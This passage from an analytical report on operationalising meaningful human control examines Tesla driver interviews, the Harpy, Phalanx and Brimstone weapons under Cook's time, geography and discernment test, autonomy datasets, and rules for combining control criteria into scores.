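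|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely at once | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Wait, then pass with a wide gap | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | **0.75** | 0.79 |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | **0.91** |

Each weight favours a different manoeuvre. Suppose the tracking ratio is the share of encounters in which the car chooses the manoeuvre with the highest score. A car that always waits and then passes with a wide gap has a tracking ratio of 100% if *w* is 0.5, and zero if *w* is 0.2 or 0.9. The car behaves the same way in all three cases, and only the assessor's weighting of the reasons differs. A tracking ratio is therefore meaningless without the list of reasons and weights used to calculate it.

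In the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) looks at where such a list could come from. Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles about ethically ambiguous situations in everyday traffic. Several reasons usually applied at once, ranging from social norms to split-second adjustments. Their importance depended on the context, which counts against fixed weights. Suryana then translated reasons into a form software can process and added a supervisory layer to existing motion-planning software, so engineers don't have to design a new controller. The layer evaluates a car's possible paths against the reasons of the people involved.

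The dissertation also includes driving-simulator experiments. Recorded driving data could partly capture tracking in particular encounters, but Suryana found that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. Two drivers with their hands on the wheel may look the same even if only one knows when the car is likely to fail. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines behavioural data with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts. One of the propositions Suryana defended alongside the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control.

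### What Tesla drivers reported

Most of these measures had been tried only on hypothetical cases, simulations or past crashes. Suryana and colleagues studied everyday use through interviews that Sina Nordhoff and others had already conducted with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Both are level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise constantly. The researchers analysed 99 of the 103 interviews, leaving out four in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and the interviewers did not introduce the idea of meaningful human control.

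To assess tracking, the researchers chose four safety features, namely automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. They used a program to search the transcripts for related words close together, such as "emergency" and "braking". They then judged each passage on whether the feature's performance matched Tesla's published description, which they used to represent the manufacturer's expectations, and whether the driver felt safe and trusted the feature.

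The three criteria for tracing came from Tesla's instructions to drivers. Knowledge meant staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel, capability meant being ready to take corrective action, and moral awareness meant accepting responsibility for operating the car.

Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring met both tracking criteria in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings were inconsistent. They prevented some crashes but also reacted to obstacles that weren't there and missed debris on the road. The researchers list 14 typical situations across the four features. The features met both the driver's and the manufacturer's expectations in five of them, only the manufacturer's in three, and neither in six. In one of those three, the car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles for the driver's comfort. The list does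 not indicate how often each situation occurred.

On tracing, 39 participants mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one. Some rested just enough weight on the wheel for its sensor to detect. Drivers tended to be less alert with Autopilot on the motorway than with FSD Beta, which they trusted less. They were less ready to take over when they were more confident in the system. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility. The researchers concluded that the two systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control.

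That conclusion is plausible, but the sample and the evidence limit it. The participants came largely from Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The study relies on what drivers remembered and chose to report, with no recordings of what the cars did.

More fundamentally, the tracing criteria rely on the manufacturer's rules. They count keeping both hands on the wheel as evidence of knowledge, but one driver did it mainly to avoid getting "dinged", and someone can obey that rule without knowing that bright sunlight may blind a camera. The researchers also chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. Calvert and colleagues had criticised this arrangement in 2020 because drivers cannot do what it demands of them. A weapon reviewer who took the manufacturer's manual as the standard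 would likewise learn whether crews follow it, but not whether following it gives them control.

### What carries over to weapons

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a framework for any autonomous system. It divides the system into generic components and connects them to people, organisations and processes at different distances from the technology. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) did something similar for cars, so that an assessor could follow the chain of control through vehicle and driver. For a loitering munition, the framework would produce a map from the operator and commander to the programmers who built the target profile and the lawyers who reviewed it. This map should transfer well from driving to weapons, but the measurements will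 transfer less easily because war differs from traffic in ways that affect the scores.

Other road users rarely try to make a car fail, but an enemy does try to make a weapon fail, and this can make a tracking score misleading. Suppose tests show that a munition tracks its commander's reasons in 98% of ordinary situations, and one of the failures involves a decoy transmitter on an apartment block. If the enemy sets up such decoys in half of all engagements, and they always work, the figure drops to 49%. The tests were accurate, but they sampled situations that the enemy had not yet influenced. An assessor should therefore report the worst result an enemy could plausibly cause, as well as the average.

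The relevant reasons are also harder to agree on for weapons than for cars. Drivers, manufacturers and regulators nearly all want to avoid a crash. In war, a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher, the family next door wants to survive, and a soldier beside the launcher may be trying to surrender. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whose reasons count and regard this as largely for society to decide, but in war the societies concerned are fighting each other.

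Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system must track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and not just motivating reasons, which move someone to act. This seems right, because otherwise a weapon that carried out a massacre as its commander intended would meet the tracking condition. But the assessor must then decide what the commander ought to have wanted. The law of armed conflict settles part of that, but it gives no formula for weighing harm to civilians against the military value of destroying a rocket launcher.

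States could agree on a short list of reasons that every autonomous weapon has to track, such as sparing people who surrender and stopping when ordered, and reviewers could test each one separately. This is compatible with the proposal in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2021) that designers define a "moral operational design domain" and that the system has to stay within it. For a weapon, that domain could include the familiar limits on target, area and duration.

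Road researchers also have far more trials to learn from. By 2020, drivers had covered many hundreds of millions of miles in cars with level 2 automation or higher. A munition usually destroys itself in a live test, and the next battle may differ greatly from the last. Drivers also get quicker feedback. Someone whose car brakes for no reason notices the fault at once, but a crew that fires over the horizon may never find out what it hit. These differences affect tracking more than tracing, since an examiner can question a crew about its weapon many times without firing it.

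Secrecy limits who can use these methods. Suryana and colleagues compared drivers' accounts with a public website and found their participants through social media. Researchers outside government could not do this for a weapon whose target profile is classified and whose crew is not allowed to discuss it. A state's own reviewers could, and they might learn a lot from confidential interviews with operators after exercises. The method would therefore help a government examine its own weapons much more than it would help other states check its claims.

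A recent military application, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), proposes a framework for state cyber operations that harm civilians and bases its scoring dimensions partly on the Delft conditions. The dimensions "Understand" and "Predict" fall under tracking, and "Audit" falls under tracing. "Override", which has the greatest weight, and "Time" cover the chance to intervene.

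The first of these assignments looks like a mistake. An operator who understands a weapon has met part of the tracing condition, but tracking depends on whether the weapon responds to the operator's reasons. A landmine is easy to predict and still does not track its user's reasons. The heavy weight on "Override" also brings back the operational control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to move beyond. That weight may be sensible for software that can damage civilian networks, provided someone can use the override in time. But a cyber weapon with an excellent stop command could score well even if it responded to none of its operator's reasons until someone gave that command.

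## Applying the criteria to weapons in service: Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone

Researchers outside government can rarely question the crew of a classified weapon, but manufacturers and armed forces publish enough about some weapons to check simpler criteria, such as area, duration and target profile. Harpy, Phalanx and Brimstone make good test cases because armed forces have had all three for years and people have a different role in each. Harpy searches for radars without being in contact with an operator. Phalanx shoots at missiles while a ship's crew watches. Brimstone can home in on a target that someone marks with a laser, or search an area for armoured vehicles by itself.

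### Harpy

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI survey (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), traces Harpy to Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon, when Israeli forces used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles very successfully against air defences. Harpy does the same job with one munition. Before launch, the crew sets the area where Harpy may attack, its route there and the types of radar it should look for. The crew can also rank the targets.

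Harpy then leaves its canister, flies to the area and switches on a receiver that picks up radar signals. If a signal matches the target profile, Harpy dives on the transmitter and explodes. If none of the preferred radars is transmitting, it moves on to secondary targets. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

In its brochure *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls Harpy "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". The brochure mentions no way of calling the weapon back. On its website, IAI advertises that crews can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". This is a military advantage because air defence units move and hide, but it also means that the crew may know very little about what surrounds the radar that Harpy hits.

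Published figures for the Harpy's endurance range from 2 to 9 hours. *IAI Harpy*, an entry in an online military reference, gives 2 hours, and Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, gives 2.5. Palladyne AI's product page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, gives up to 9 hours, the same figure Boulanin and Verbruggen give for a newer version, the Harpy NG. The sources are probably describing different versions under one name.

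Endurance is also longer than the time spent searching. The reference entry lists a range of 200 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so a Harpy that can fly for 2.5 hours and has to cover the full 200 kilometres would arrive with about 85 minutes left. The whole 2.5 hours still counts for an assessor, because the crew's information starts to go out of date at launch.

Later weapons in the Harpy family allow a larger human role. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Harpy NG and Harop can operate autonomously or with a person in the loop, who can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. The smaller Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar receiver. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage, while the company's product page also offers fully autonomous operation as an option. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons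 systems*, notes that promotional material often leaves it unclear what a weapon does, because some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point and others prefer to stress human decisions.

A weapon that allows more human intervention can also have a broader target profile. Azerbaijan used Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with a person in the loop, and hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. The original Harpy could not have attacked the bus, because a bus has no radar. Harop's camera gave the operator a chance to call off a bad strike, but it also allowed the weapon to attack many more kinds of object.

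### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies use when a missile has got past a ship's other defences. The naval reference site NavWeaps gives this sequence for a gun in automatic mode:

1. The search radar detects an approaching object about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away, and the software begins to track it and assigns a priority.
2. At about 5 nautical miles, a second radar locks on.
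3. At about 2 nautical miles, the gun opens fire. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the gun corrects its aim.
4. The gun fires until the target disappears from the radar or breaks up, and then moves on to the next. It can process up to six threats at a time.

Phalanx's software checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew can adjust. A friendly aircraft can meet all three conditions, and Phalanx does not read the friend-or-foe signal from the aircraft's transponder. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews of air defence systems generally reduce the risk of firing on civilian or friendly aircraft by entering those aircraft's flight paths into the system.

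For a missile flying at 300 metres per second, these distances give the crew about 49 seconds between detection and the first shot, or 19 seconds if they start only when the second radar locks on. The operator in the earlier ship's gun example needed 19 seconds to notice, judge and stop an engagement. Against a missile flying at 900 metres per second, the crew would have about 16 seconds from detection and 6 from lock-on. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that a commander can stop an air defence system at any time, but a commander using Phalanx will often be in time to stop only the second burst.

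Ammunition physically limits how much Phalanx can do by itself. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists a capacity of 1,550 rounds and a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft. Phalanx therefore runs out after about 21 seconds of continuous fire, and the crew has to reload it.

The size of the area is less obvious, because it depends on which range is used. NavWeaps lists a maximum effective range of about 1.5 kilometres for one type of round, which gives a circle of 7 square kilometres around the ship. But the same round can travel 5.5 kilometres, which gives 95 square kilometres. The difference mattered in February 1991, when the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to decoy an Iraqi missile. Four rounds hit the Missouri, about 5 kilometres away, but nobody was hurt.

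Two other incidents show why the operating mode is poor evidence of good control. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. An inquiry found that the gun was under manual control and that an officer had given the order to fire too early. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. A gun on standby would fully meet any test of human control, but it did not protect the Stark, which helps explain why navies accept less human control in dangerous waters.

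Versions of Phalanx differ in ways that affect the score. The first ones engaged only aircraft and missiles. Block 1B, which entered service in 1999, added a stabilised camera system and can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, its control stations let operators identify a target by sight before engaging it. This should help a lot with a speedboat that might belong to a fisherman, but much less with a missile. The US Army's land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, using rounds that self-destruct in the air so that live ammunition does not fall on people below.

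### Brimstone

Britain's Royal Air Force wanted Brimstone to let one aircraft attack several armoured vehicles in a single pass. According to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a briefing by a squadron weapons leader (Mulholland, 2006), the crew of the original version entered the target's position, the points at which the missile should start and stop searching, the point at which it should destroy itself, and one of three attack modes before launch.

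- **Point attack:** every missile searches the same small area.
- **Column attack:** each missile takes a different vehicle in a line.
- **Area attack:** between 3 and 12 missiles each search a different area around the target's position.

After launch, the missile flies to the start of its search area and scans the ground with a short-wavelength radar. The software compares the radar images with its target profile. If the missile finds no match before the end of the search area, it flies on and destroys itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the later Dual-Mode Brimstone attacks only armoured vehicles when it searches by itself, and that it can reject buses, cars and buildings.

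Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish between targeting a particular line of tanks and targeting a box on a map. Under this distinction, Brimstone is an autonomous weapon system when a crew that believes there are tanks somewhere near a crossroads uses the area mode, but arguably not when the crew fires at a column it has seen.

The dual-mode version added laser guidance. A person can keep a laser on the target, with or without the radar, or let the radar guide the missile without further input. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), advertises an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability", but Boulanin and Verbruggen say that the missile has no such mode, only optional guidance from an external laser. The disagreement may be about words, since a person who steers the missile with a laser is in the loop in the ordinary sense. But an assessor who relied on the data sheet might wrongly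 assume that a crew can call off a missile already searching on its own. Army Technology describes the missile as needing no further contact with the aircraft after launch.

Brimstone leaves much less time for circumstances to change than Harpy does. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, gives ranges of 20 kilometres for the first version and 60 for Brimstone 2 when launched from a fixed-wing aircraft. At the speed of sound, those distances take about one minute and three minutes, though these times are rough because the missile's speed changes during flight. Janes' *UK MOD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade* reports that a better battery gave the later Brimstone 3A a 30% longer engagement and over 20% more range.

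In trials in 2005, the Royal Air Force fired 22 of the original missiles and scored 21 hits. This is a good result, but a missile that missed one time in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing at least as well. The hit rate also measures reliability, not whether the missile would reject a bus. To test that, testers would have to put buses in the search area and count how many the missile rejected. Even a perfect result would leave the problem of vehicles that match the target profile but are not lawful targets, such as an armoured ambulance or a tank whose crew has surrendered.

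### Cook's test of time, geography and discernment

Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, thought that "meaningful human control" was a good standard but useless without a way of applying it. Cook proposed that weapon reviewers judge three factors:

- **Time:** how long the weapon could go between the loss of direct human control and its last possible strike. Direct control means that an operator can still abort or divert the attack.
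- **Geography:** how large an area the weapon could strike in, and what kind of place it is. A large stretch of empty ocean can score better than a few city blocks.
- **Discernment:** how well the weapon tells targets from other things before it strikes, and whether it has to. A mine that explodes under anyone is at the bottom of this scale. At the top is a drone that looks for one particular target and strikes only if it can identify it and expects acceptable harm to others.

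Reviewers judge the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do very well on the rest. Cook discusses how the test applies to four systems but gives no numerical scores.

| System | Time | Geography | Discernment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Virtually unlimited | Depends on where soldiers lay it | Very low | Likely to fail, unless soldiers lay it only where there are no civilians and remove it once the fighting ends or civilians arrive |
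| Anti-vehicle mine | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Somewhat higher, but cannot tell a tank from a large lorry | None stated |
| AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 kilometres of launch, high in the air | Tracks only the designated target | Scores much higher than the mine |
| ACTUV, a planned uncrewed vessel for hunting submarines | Up to 90 days | Possibly huge stretches of ocean | Unknown | Probably between the mine and AMRAAM |

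Cook's examples make the test look easier than it is. A pilot picks the target for AMRAAM, so it isn't an autonomous weapon system, and ACTUV was still a plan. Mines are the only example that is both autonomous and in service, and hardly anyone thinks an anti-personnel mine is under good control. Cook describes Harpy and Phalanx earlier in the paper but does not score them, and does not mention Brimstone.

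Cook suggested several ways to improve ACTUV's score, such as making it check in with an operator regularly, shrinking its patrol area or narrowing its target profile. These are changes to the instructions as much as to the machine. The verdict on the mine likewise depends on where soldiers lay it and whether they collect it afterwards. In practice, the test's results depend mostly on how a weapon is used, although Cook presents the test as a way of judging systems.

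Cook conceded that governments would exploit the grey area and could argue endlessly about how to weigh the factors. The reply was that lawyers already balance military advantage against civilian harm without a formula. This is fair, but a court weighing proportionality usually judges a particular attack, while a reviewer who approves a weapon before its first use has to imagine the attacks.

### The three weapons side by side

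In the table, plain type shows what the sources report, and italics show this report's own estimates and judgments. The Brimstone column covers only the mode in which the missile searches for targets by itself.

| | Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode | Brimstone searching an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 to 2.5 hours in the air; 9 hours for Harpy NG | Opens fire when the missile is about 2 nautical miles away; *stays on for as long as the crew chooses* | *About one to three minutes* |
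| Geography | Area set before launch; range about 200 kilometres | Effective range about 1.5 kilometres; *up to 95 square kilometres if stray rounds count* | Search area set before launch; range 20 to 60 kilometres, depending on the version |
| Target profile | Signals from chosen types of radar | Objects approaching the ship within set speed limits | Radar images of armoured vehicles |
| *Main weakness of the profile* | *Ignores whatever is near the radar* | *Matches friendly aircraft* | *Matches protected or friendly armoured vehicles* |
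| Ability to intervene | None in the original; possible in some modes of newer versions | Crew can switch it off at any time; *often too late for the first burst* | None after launch |
| *Likely result under Cook's test* | *Weak on time; depends on the place* | *Strong at sea if the airspace is clear* | *Strong if the crew has just checked the area* |

Brimstone does best on the time criterion, even though nobody can stop it after launch. If the crew watches an empty stretch of desert until launch, their information is about a minute old when the missile strikes. A Harpy crew with equally good information at launch may still be relying on it two hours later. An off-switch would therefore improve Harpy much more than Brimstone.

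Cook's time factor is hard to apply to Phalanx. The crew can abort at any moment, so on a literal reading they never lose control and the time is zero. But Cook says in a footnote that a system too fast for practical intervention should count as fully autonomous. On that reading, the time is measured from when the crew switches to automatic mode, and it might be a whole night. The second reading seems better, because the first treats the crew as in full control even though they may not have time to abort. The second reading would also give navies a reason to keep automatic periods short.

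### Harpy over a remote site and over a city

Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to search 100 square kilometres of desert for two hours. Reconnaissance has found an air defence battery there, but no houses or other transmitters. The munition is programmed with only the signal of that battery's radar. Nobody can call it back, but almost anything it could hit is a military objective. The commander can therefore think through the possible outcomes before launch, so it would be reasonable to judge that this use passes.

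A second commander gives the same munition the same instructions, but the 100 square kilometres now cover a coastal city. The enemy has put one battery in a park. The city also has an airport radar, a weather radar and dozens of ships with navigation radars. A checklist that recorded only duration, size of area and target profile would show the same entries for both attacks.

The risk to civilians is much greater in the city than in the desert. Even if Harpy finds the right radar in the city, its warhead of about 32 kilograms explodes in a park where people may be walking. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that existing targeting software cannot detect civilians around a target. The receiver could also mistake one of the city's many civilian transmitters for the radar, which could not happen in the desert because there are none there.

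Soldiers who expect a Harpy will switch off their radar, which makes this worse. Harpy then breaks off its attack and keeps searching, while the airport and the ships probably keep transmitting. While the battery's radar is off, every radar signal in the city comes from a civilian source, so any match is a mistake. Tests in which the hostile radar stayed on would not reveal these mistakes.

Some civilian radars are also harder to classify. An airport radar could be a lawful target if it passes its data to the air force, but airliners may be relying on it to land, and Harpy cannot take them into account. The second attack should fail the criteria because the commander would have to decide before launch whether a strike on that radar at any time over two hours was acceptable, without knowing what would be in the air when it happened.

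A tighter search, limited to one square kilometre and ten minutes, might be acceptable if troops had cleared the park and the streets around it. But a commander who knew that much about the battery's position could usually aim an ordinary guided weapon at it. In a city, Harpy is hardest to justify when nobody knows where the radar is, which is also when it is most useful.

The setting can also change whether Phalanx and Brimstone meet the criteria. A Phalanx in automatic mode has little to hit in the open ocean except missiles, but in a harbour its stray rounds could land in the town. A Brimstone search area that contained only a tank column at noon might contain ambulances collecting the wounded an hour later. An assessor's report is therefore incomplete if it records a pass without the mode, the type of place and the age of the crew's information.

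### What the larger datasets record

Researchers have also surveyed hundreds of weapons at once, mostly to find out what machines can already do. Heather Roff built a dataset of deployed weapons from the five largest arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Limiting the dataset to those countries would leave out the Israeli Harpy. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of project slides by Roff and Richard Moyes, gives the total as 256 weapons. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that the total had reached 284 by November 2016.

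Roff coded each weapon on about 20 variables. Nearly all are yes-or-no questions, such as whether it can navigate, rank targets or learn, although fire control runs from 0 to 4. Weighted sums of these variables give three indices, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Self-mobility** covers movement, navigation, homing and persistence.
- **Self-direction** covers finding, identifying and ranking targets.
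- **Self-determination** covers the decision to engage, sharing information with other systems, setting and changing goals, and learning.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two indices, and few if any had much self-determination. Roff also found that newer development focused more on communications and target identification than on hardware. This helps anticipate where control will become difficult, because a weapon that can change its own plan is harder to predict than one that only steers well.

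SIPRI's 2017 survey is broader. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded the type, purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous functions of 381 military systems, some of them unarmed. They sorted the functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring the system's own condition. They found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting:

| What the system does | Number |
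|---|---|
| Suggests targets, and a person decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can engage without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helps with targeting, but it is unclear whether it can engage by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for others, and is almost always unarmed | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems are defences against incoming projectiles. Only four loitering munitions in service could find and attack targets by themselves. All four were Israeli, and three belonged to the Harpy family. The United States, Britain and Germany had each started similar projects and cancelled them, partly because of controversy over letting a machine choose targets. The survey discusses Brimstone but leaves guided missiles out of the main dataset, because covering them all would have required a separate study.

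Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended that the Geneva delegates take loitering munitions as a case study and vary the place, the search time and the operator's role until their use became unacceptable. That exercise would produce judgments about control, which the dataset does not contain.

Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode went into more detail on fewer weapons. Their *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) covers 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. It gives each system's history, maximum range, types of target, variants and automated features. Their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) does much the same for 24 loitering munitions. They relied on brochures, press releases and news reports, which are sometimes vague or contradictory, so two assessors could start from different facts about the same weapon.

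None of these projects measures human control, and a low autonomy score does not imply a high degree of control. A landmine cannot move, navigate, rank targets, communicate or learn. It would get zero for self-mobility and very little on the other two indices, but its user has almost no control over it once it is in the ground. Brimstone has far more autonomous functions, yet its crew has more control when it is used over a freshly checked area. The Harpy would get the same scores over the desert as over the city, because the variables describe only the munition.

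Even about the machine, published sources show only its capabilities. Watts explained in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry, that outsiders generally cannot tell whether a weapon operates autonomously in practice, because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. An army might have a munition with an autonomous mode but forbid the use of that mode. Conversely, Watts and Bode's separate study of air defence crews found operators who were formally in charge but had lost track of what the system was doing.

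A dataset on human control would need one entry for each use of a weapon, recording the mode, the area, the running time, what the crew knew and whether anyone could have stopped the strike in time. Armed forces have much of this in their mission records. The American reviews and reports described earlier would be a natural place to collect it, but they are organised by weapon, like the public datasets.

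## Must every condition be met, or can strengths offset weaknesses?

Under Cook's test, a Brimstone missile's short flight can make up for its lack of an off-switch. A checklist that requires an off-switch would fail the missile however short its flight. Two assessors who agree on every individual score can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they combine the scores differently.

### Four scoring rules

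Suppose an assessor scores a weapon from 0 to 1 on each of *n* criteria. The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and the criteria have weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1.

- **Conjunctive rule.** The weapon passes only if every score reaches its own threshold: sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every criterion. To rank weapons in the same spirit, the assessor can compare their lowest scores, min(s₁, …, sₙ).
- **Weighted index.** The assessor adds up the weighted scores: w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. With equal weights this is the plain average.
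- **Geometric mean.** The assessor multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root: (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).
- **Floors plus an index.** The weapon fails if any score is below its floor. If it clears them all, the index decides.

In an invented example, Weapon A scores 0.9 for predictability, 0.9 for operator understanding and 0.2 for time to intervene. Weapon B scores 0.6 on all three.

| Rule | Weapon A | Weapon B | Better weapon |
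|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.60 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Floor of 0.5, then the average | Fails | 0.60 | B |

An assessor who averages the scores lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. Losing 0.1 on time to intervene lowers the average as much as losing 0.1 on predictability, even if the operator has hardly any time left to lose. An assessor who uses the lowest score treats control as only as good as its weakest part, so raising A's predictability to 1.0 would not raise its overall score. The Delft procedure for scoring tracing uses the lowest score.

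The geometric mean allows some compensation, but the lower a score already is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further drop. If A's 0.2 fell to 0.1, one of its other scores would have to double to 1.8, which is above the top of the scale. Floors also allow compensation, but only among weapons that reach the minimum on every condition.

The rules also give designers different incentives. Suppose the maker of weapon A can raise only one score, by 0.1. The average rises to 0.70 whichever score the maker picks. The geometric mean rises to 0.62 if the maker improves time to intervene, but only to 0.56 if the maker improves predictability. Under a conjunctive rule with thresholds of 0.5, neither improvement changes the verdict, so the maker might make neither.

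As the list of criteria grows, the geometric mean penalizes a single very low score less, and the conjunctive rule becomes more likely to reject a sound weapon by mistake. With three criteria, two perfect scores and a 0.01 give a geometric mean of 0.22. With ten criteria, nine perfect scores and a 0.01 give 0.63, which is higher than weapon B's score, although a score of exactly zero would still make the mean zero. Under the conjunctive rule, if assessors wrongly fail a sound weapon on each criterion 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, a list of ten criteria will reject about 40% of sound weapons.

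One practical advantage of the conjunctive rule is that it needs no common scale. An assessor can require at least 25 seconds to intervene and at most 10 square kilometres of search area without deciding how many seconds are worth a square kilometre. Every other rule in the table requires someone to convert both measures into scores first.

### What a weight means

People usually choose weights to show how important each criterion is. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country rankings, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that weights in an average or a geometric mean instead set how large a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. Suppose a lawyer thinks that a human decision matters twice as much as predictability, and gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.25. In a weighted average, a gain of 0.2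 on predictability then makes up for a loss of 0.1 on the human decision, which the lawyer may never have meant to accept.

The weights can also decide which weapon scores higher. Weapon A has the higher weighted average if time to intervene gets less than about 43% of the weight, but it has the higher weighted geometric mean only if that weight is below about 27%. A government that preferred A could choose a weight of 25%, which gives A the higher score under both rules, and it would be hard to prove that 25% was wrong.

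A more basic difficulty is that adding up scores makes sense only under preference independence, which means that how much of one criterion makes up for a shortfall in another must not depend on the scores for the rest. The OECD gives the example of several acidifying pollutants that together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Criteria for human control interact in a similar way. An off-switch is worth much more on a Harpy than on a Brimstone, and little on either if the operator cannot tell when to use it, so no fixed weight for the ability to intervene can be right in all these cases.

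For people who want weights to express importance, the handbook's alternative is to compare the weapons one criterion at a time and assign each criterion's whole weight to the weapon that does better on it. Weapon A wins because it is better on two of the three criteria, and it would still win if its time to intervene were zero. The OECD's name for this method, "non-compensatory", is therefore misleading, because it suggests that A's weak score would count heavily against it. The method ignores how large the differences are. It also only ranks the weapons against each other, so it cannot show whether either is good enough.

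The handbook tests how much these choices matter by applying them to 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking based on eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. With equal weights, South Korea came 5th under the average and 16th under the geometric mean. Its scores were uneven, like weapon A's, with a great many patents but little internet use and low royalties from abroad.

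The next test varied several choices at once, including the rule for combining scores, the weighting method, the experts who supplied the weights and the indicators included. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank. The combining rule alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in this average, more than any other single choice. The weighting method alone accounted for only about 4%, but it had much more influence in combination with the other choices. Countries at the top and bottom of the ranking moved least.

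A weapon review has to end in a yes or a no rather than a ranking, as a country index does, but the result still suggests where the choice of rule is likely to matter. Under almost any rule, an unmarked minefield would fail and a missile that a pilot guides onto a tank would pass. Most of the weapons that states argue about fall between these two. A reviewer who uses an index should therefore publish the separate scores and show whether the verdict changes under another rule. The OECD similarly holds that an index can be useful without objectively correct weights if its makers are open about their choices.

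### The rules implied by existing frameworks

The two most influential frameworks imply a scoring rule without stating one. In 2016 Article 36 wrote that each area has its own test of sufficiency, and that a weapon must pass these tests for control as a whole to be sufficient. This is a conjunctive rule, meaning that every condition must be met. Article 36 also wrote that its elements "cumulatively contribute" to control, which on its own sounds like an index, where strengths can offset weaknesses.

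In the 2017 paper, however, the tests interact, so a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter running time. Article 36 also thought that some technologies might never allow enough control, whatever procedures surround them. Together, these points mean that a weapon must pass every test, but some thresholds vary and a few are fixed. For example, the area limit might be 10 square kilometres for a munition that recognises only warships and one square kilometre for one that attacks any large vehicle. Article 36 gave only the example of target profiles, so it is unclear whether excellent accountability could also justify a larger area. It probably should not, because knowing whom to blame for a strike does not make the weapon less likely to hit a bus.

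Boulanin and colleagues are less consistent. They write in one passage that users would have to combine all three types of control in "all foreseeable scenarios", and in another that "most foreseeable circumstances" will require all three. Only the second fits the exception they make for some weapons aimed at objects. Any combination must still give users reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and preserve human agency in the decision to use force. The three types of control can partly replace one another, but Boulanin and colleagues don't suggest that certainty can replace agency.

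Boulanin and colleagues almost certainly did not mean that a commander could accept a little illegality for a large military gain, although one sentence in their study could be read that way. It has users "balance" legal compliance, moral responsibility and military effectiveness, but the question then put to users requires all three.

### The case for necessary conditions

Suppose a gun guards an empty stretch of border against tanks. Engineers have tested it so thoroughly that everyone knows exactly what it will fire at. It arms itself whenever it loses contact with headquarters. Six months after it is installed, a cable breaks, and the gun destroys a column of tanks whose crews have come to surrender. Nobody decided to attack that column that night, and more thorough testing would not have changed that.

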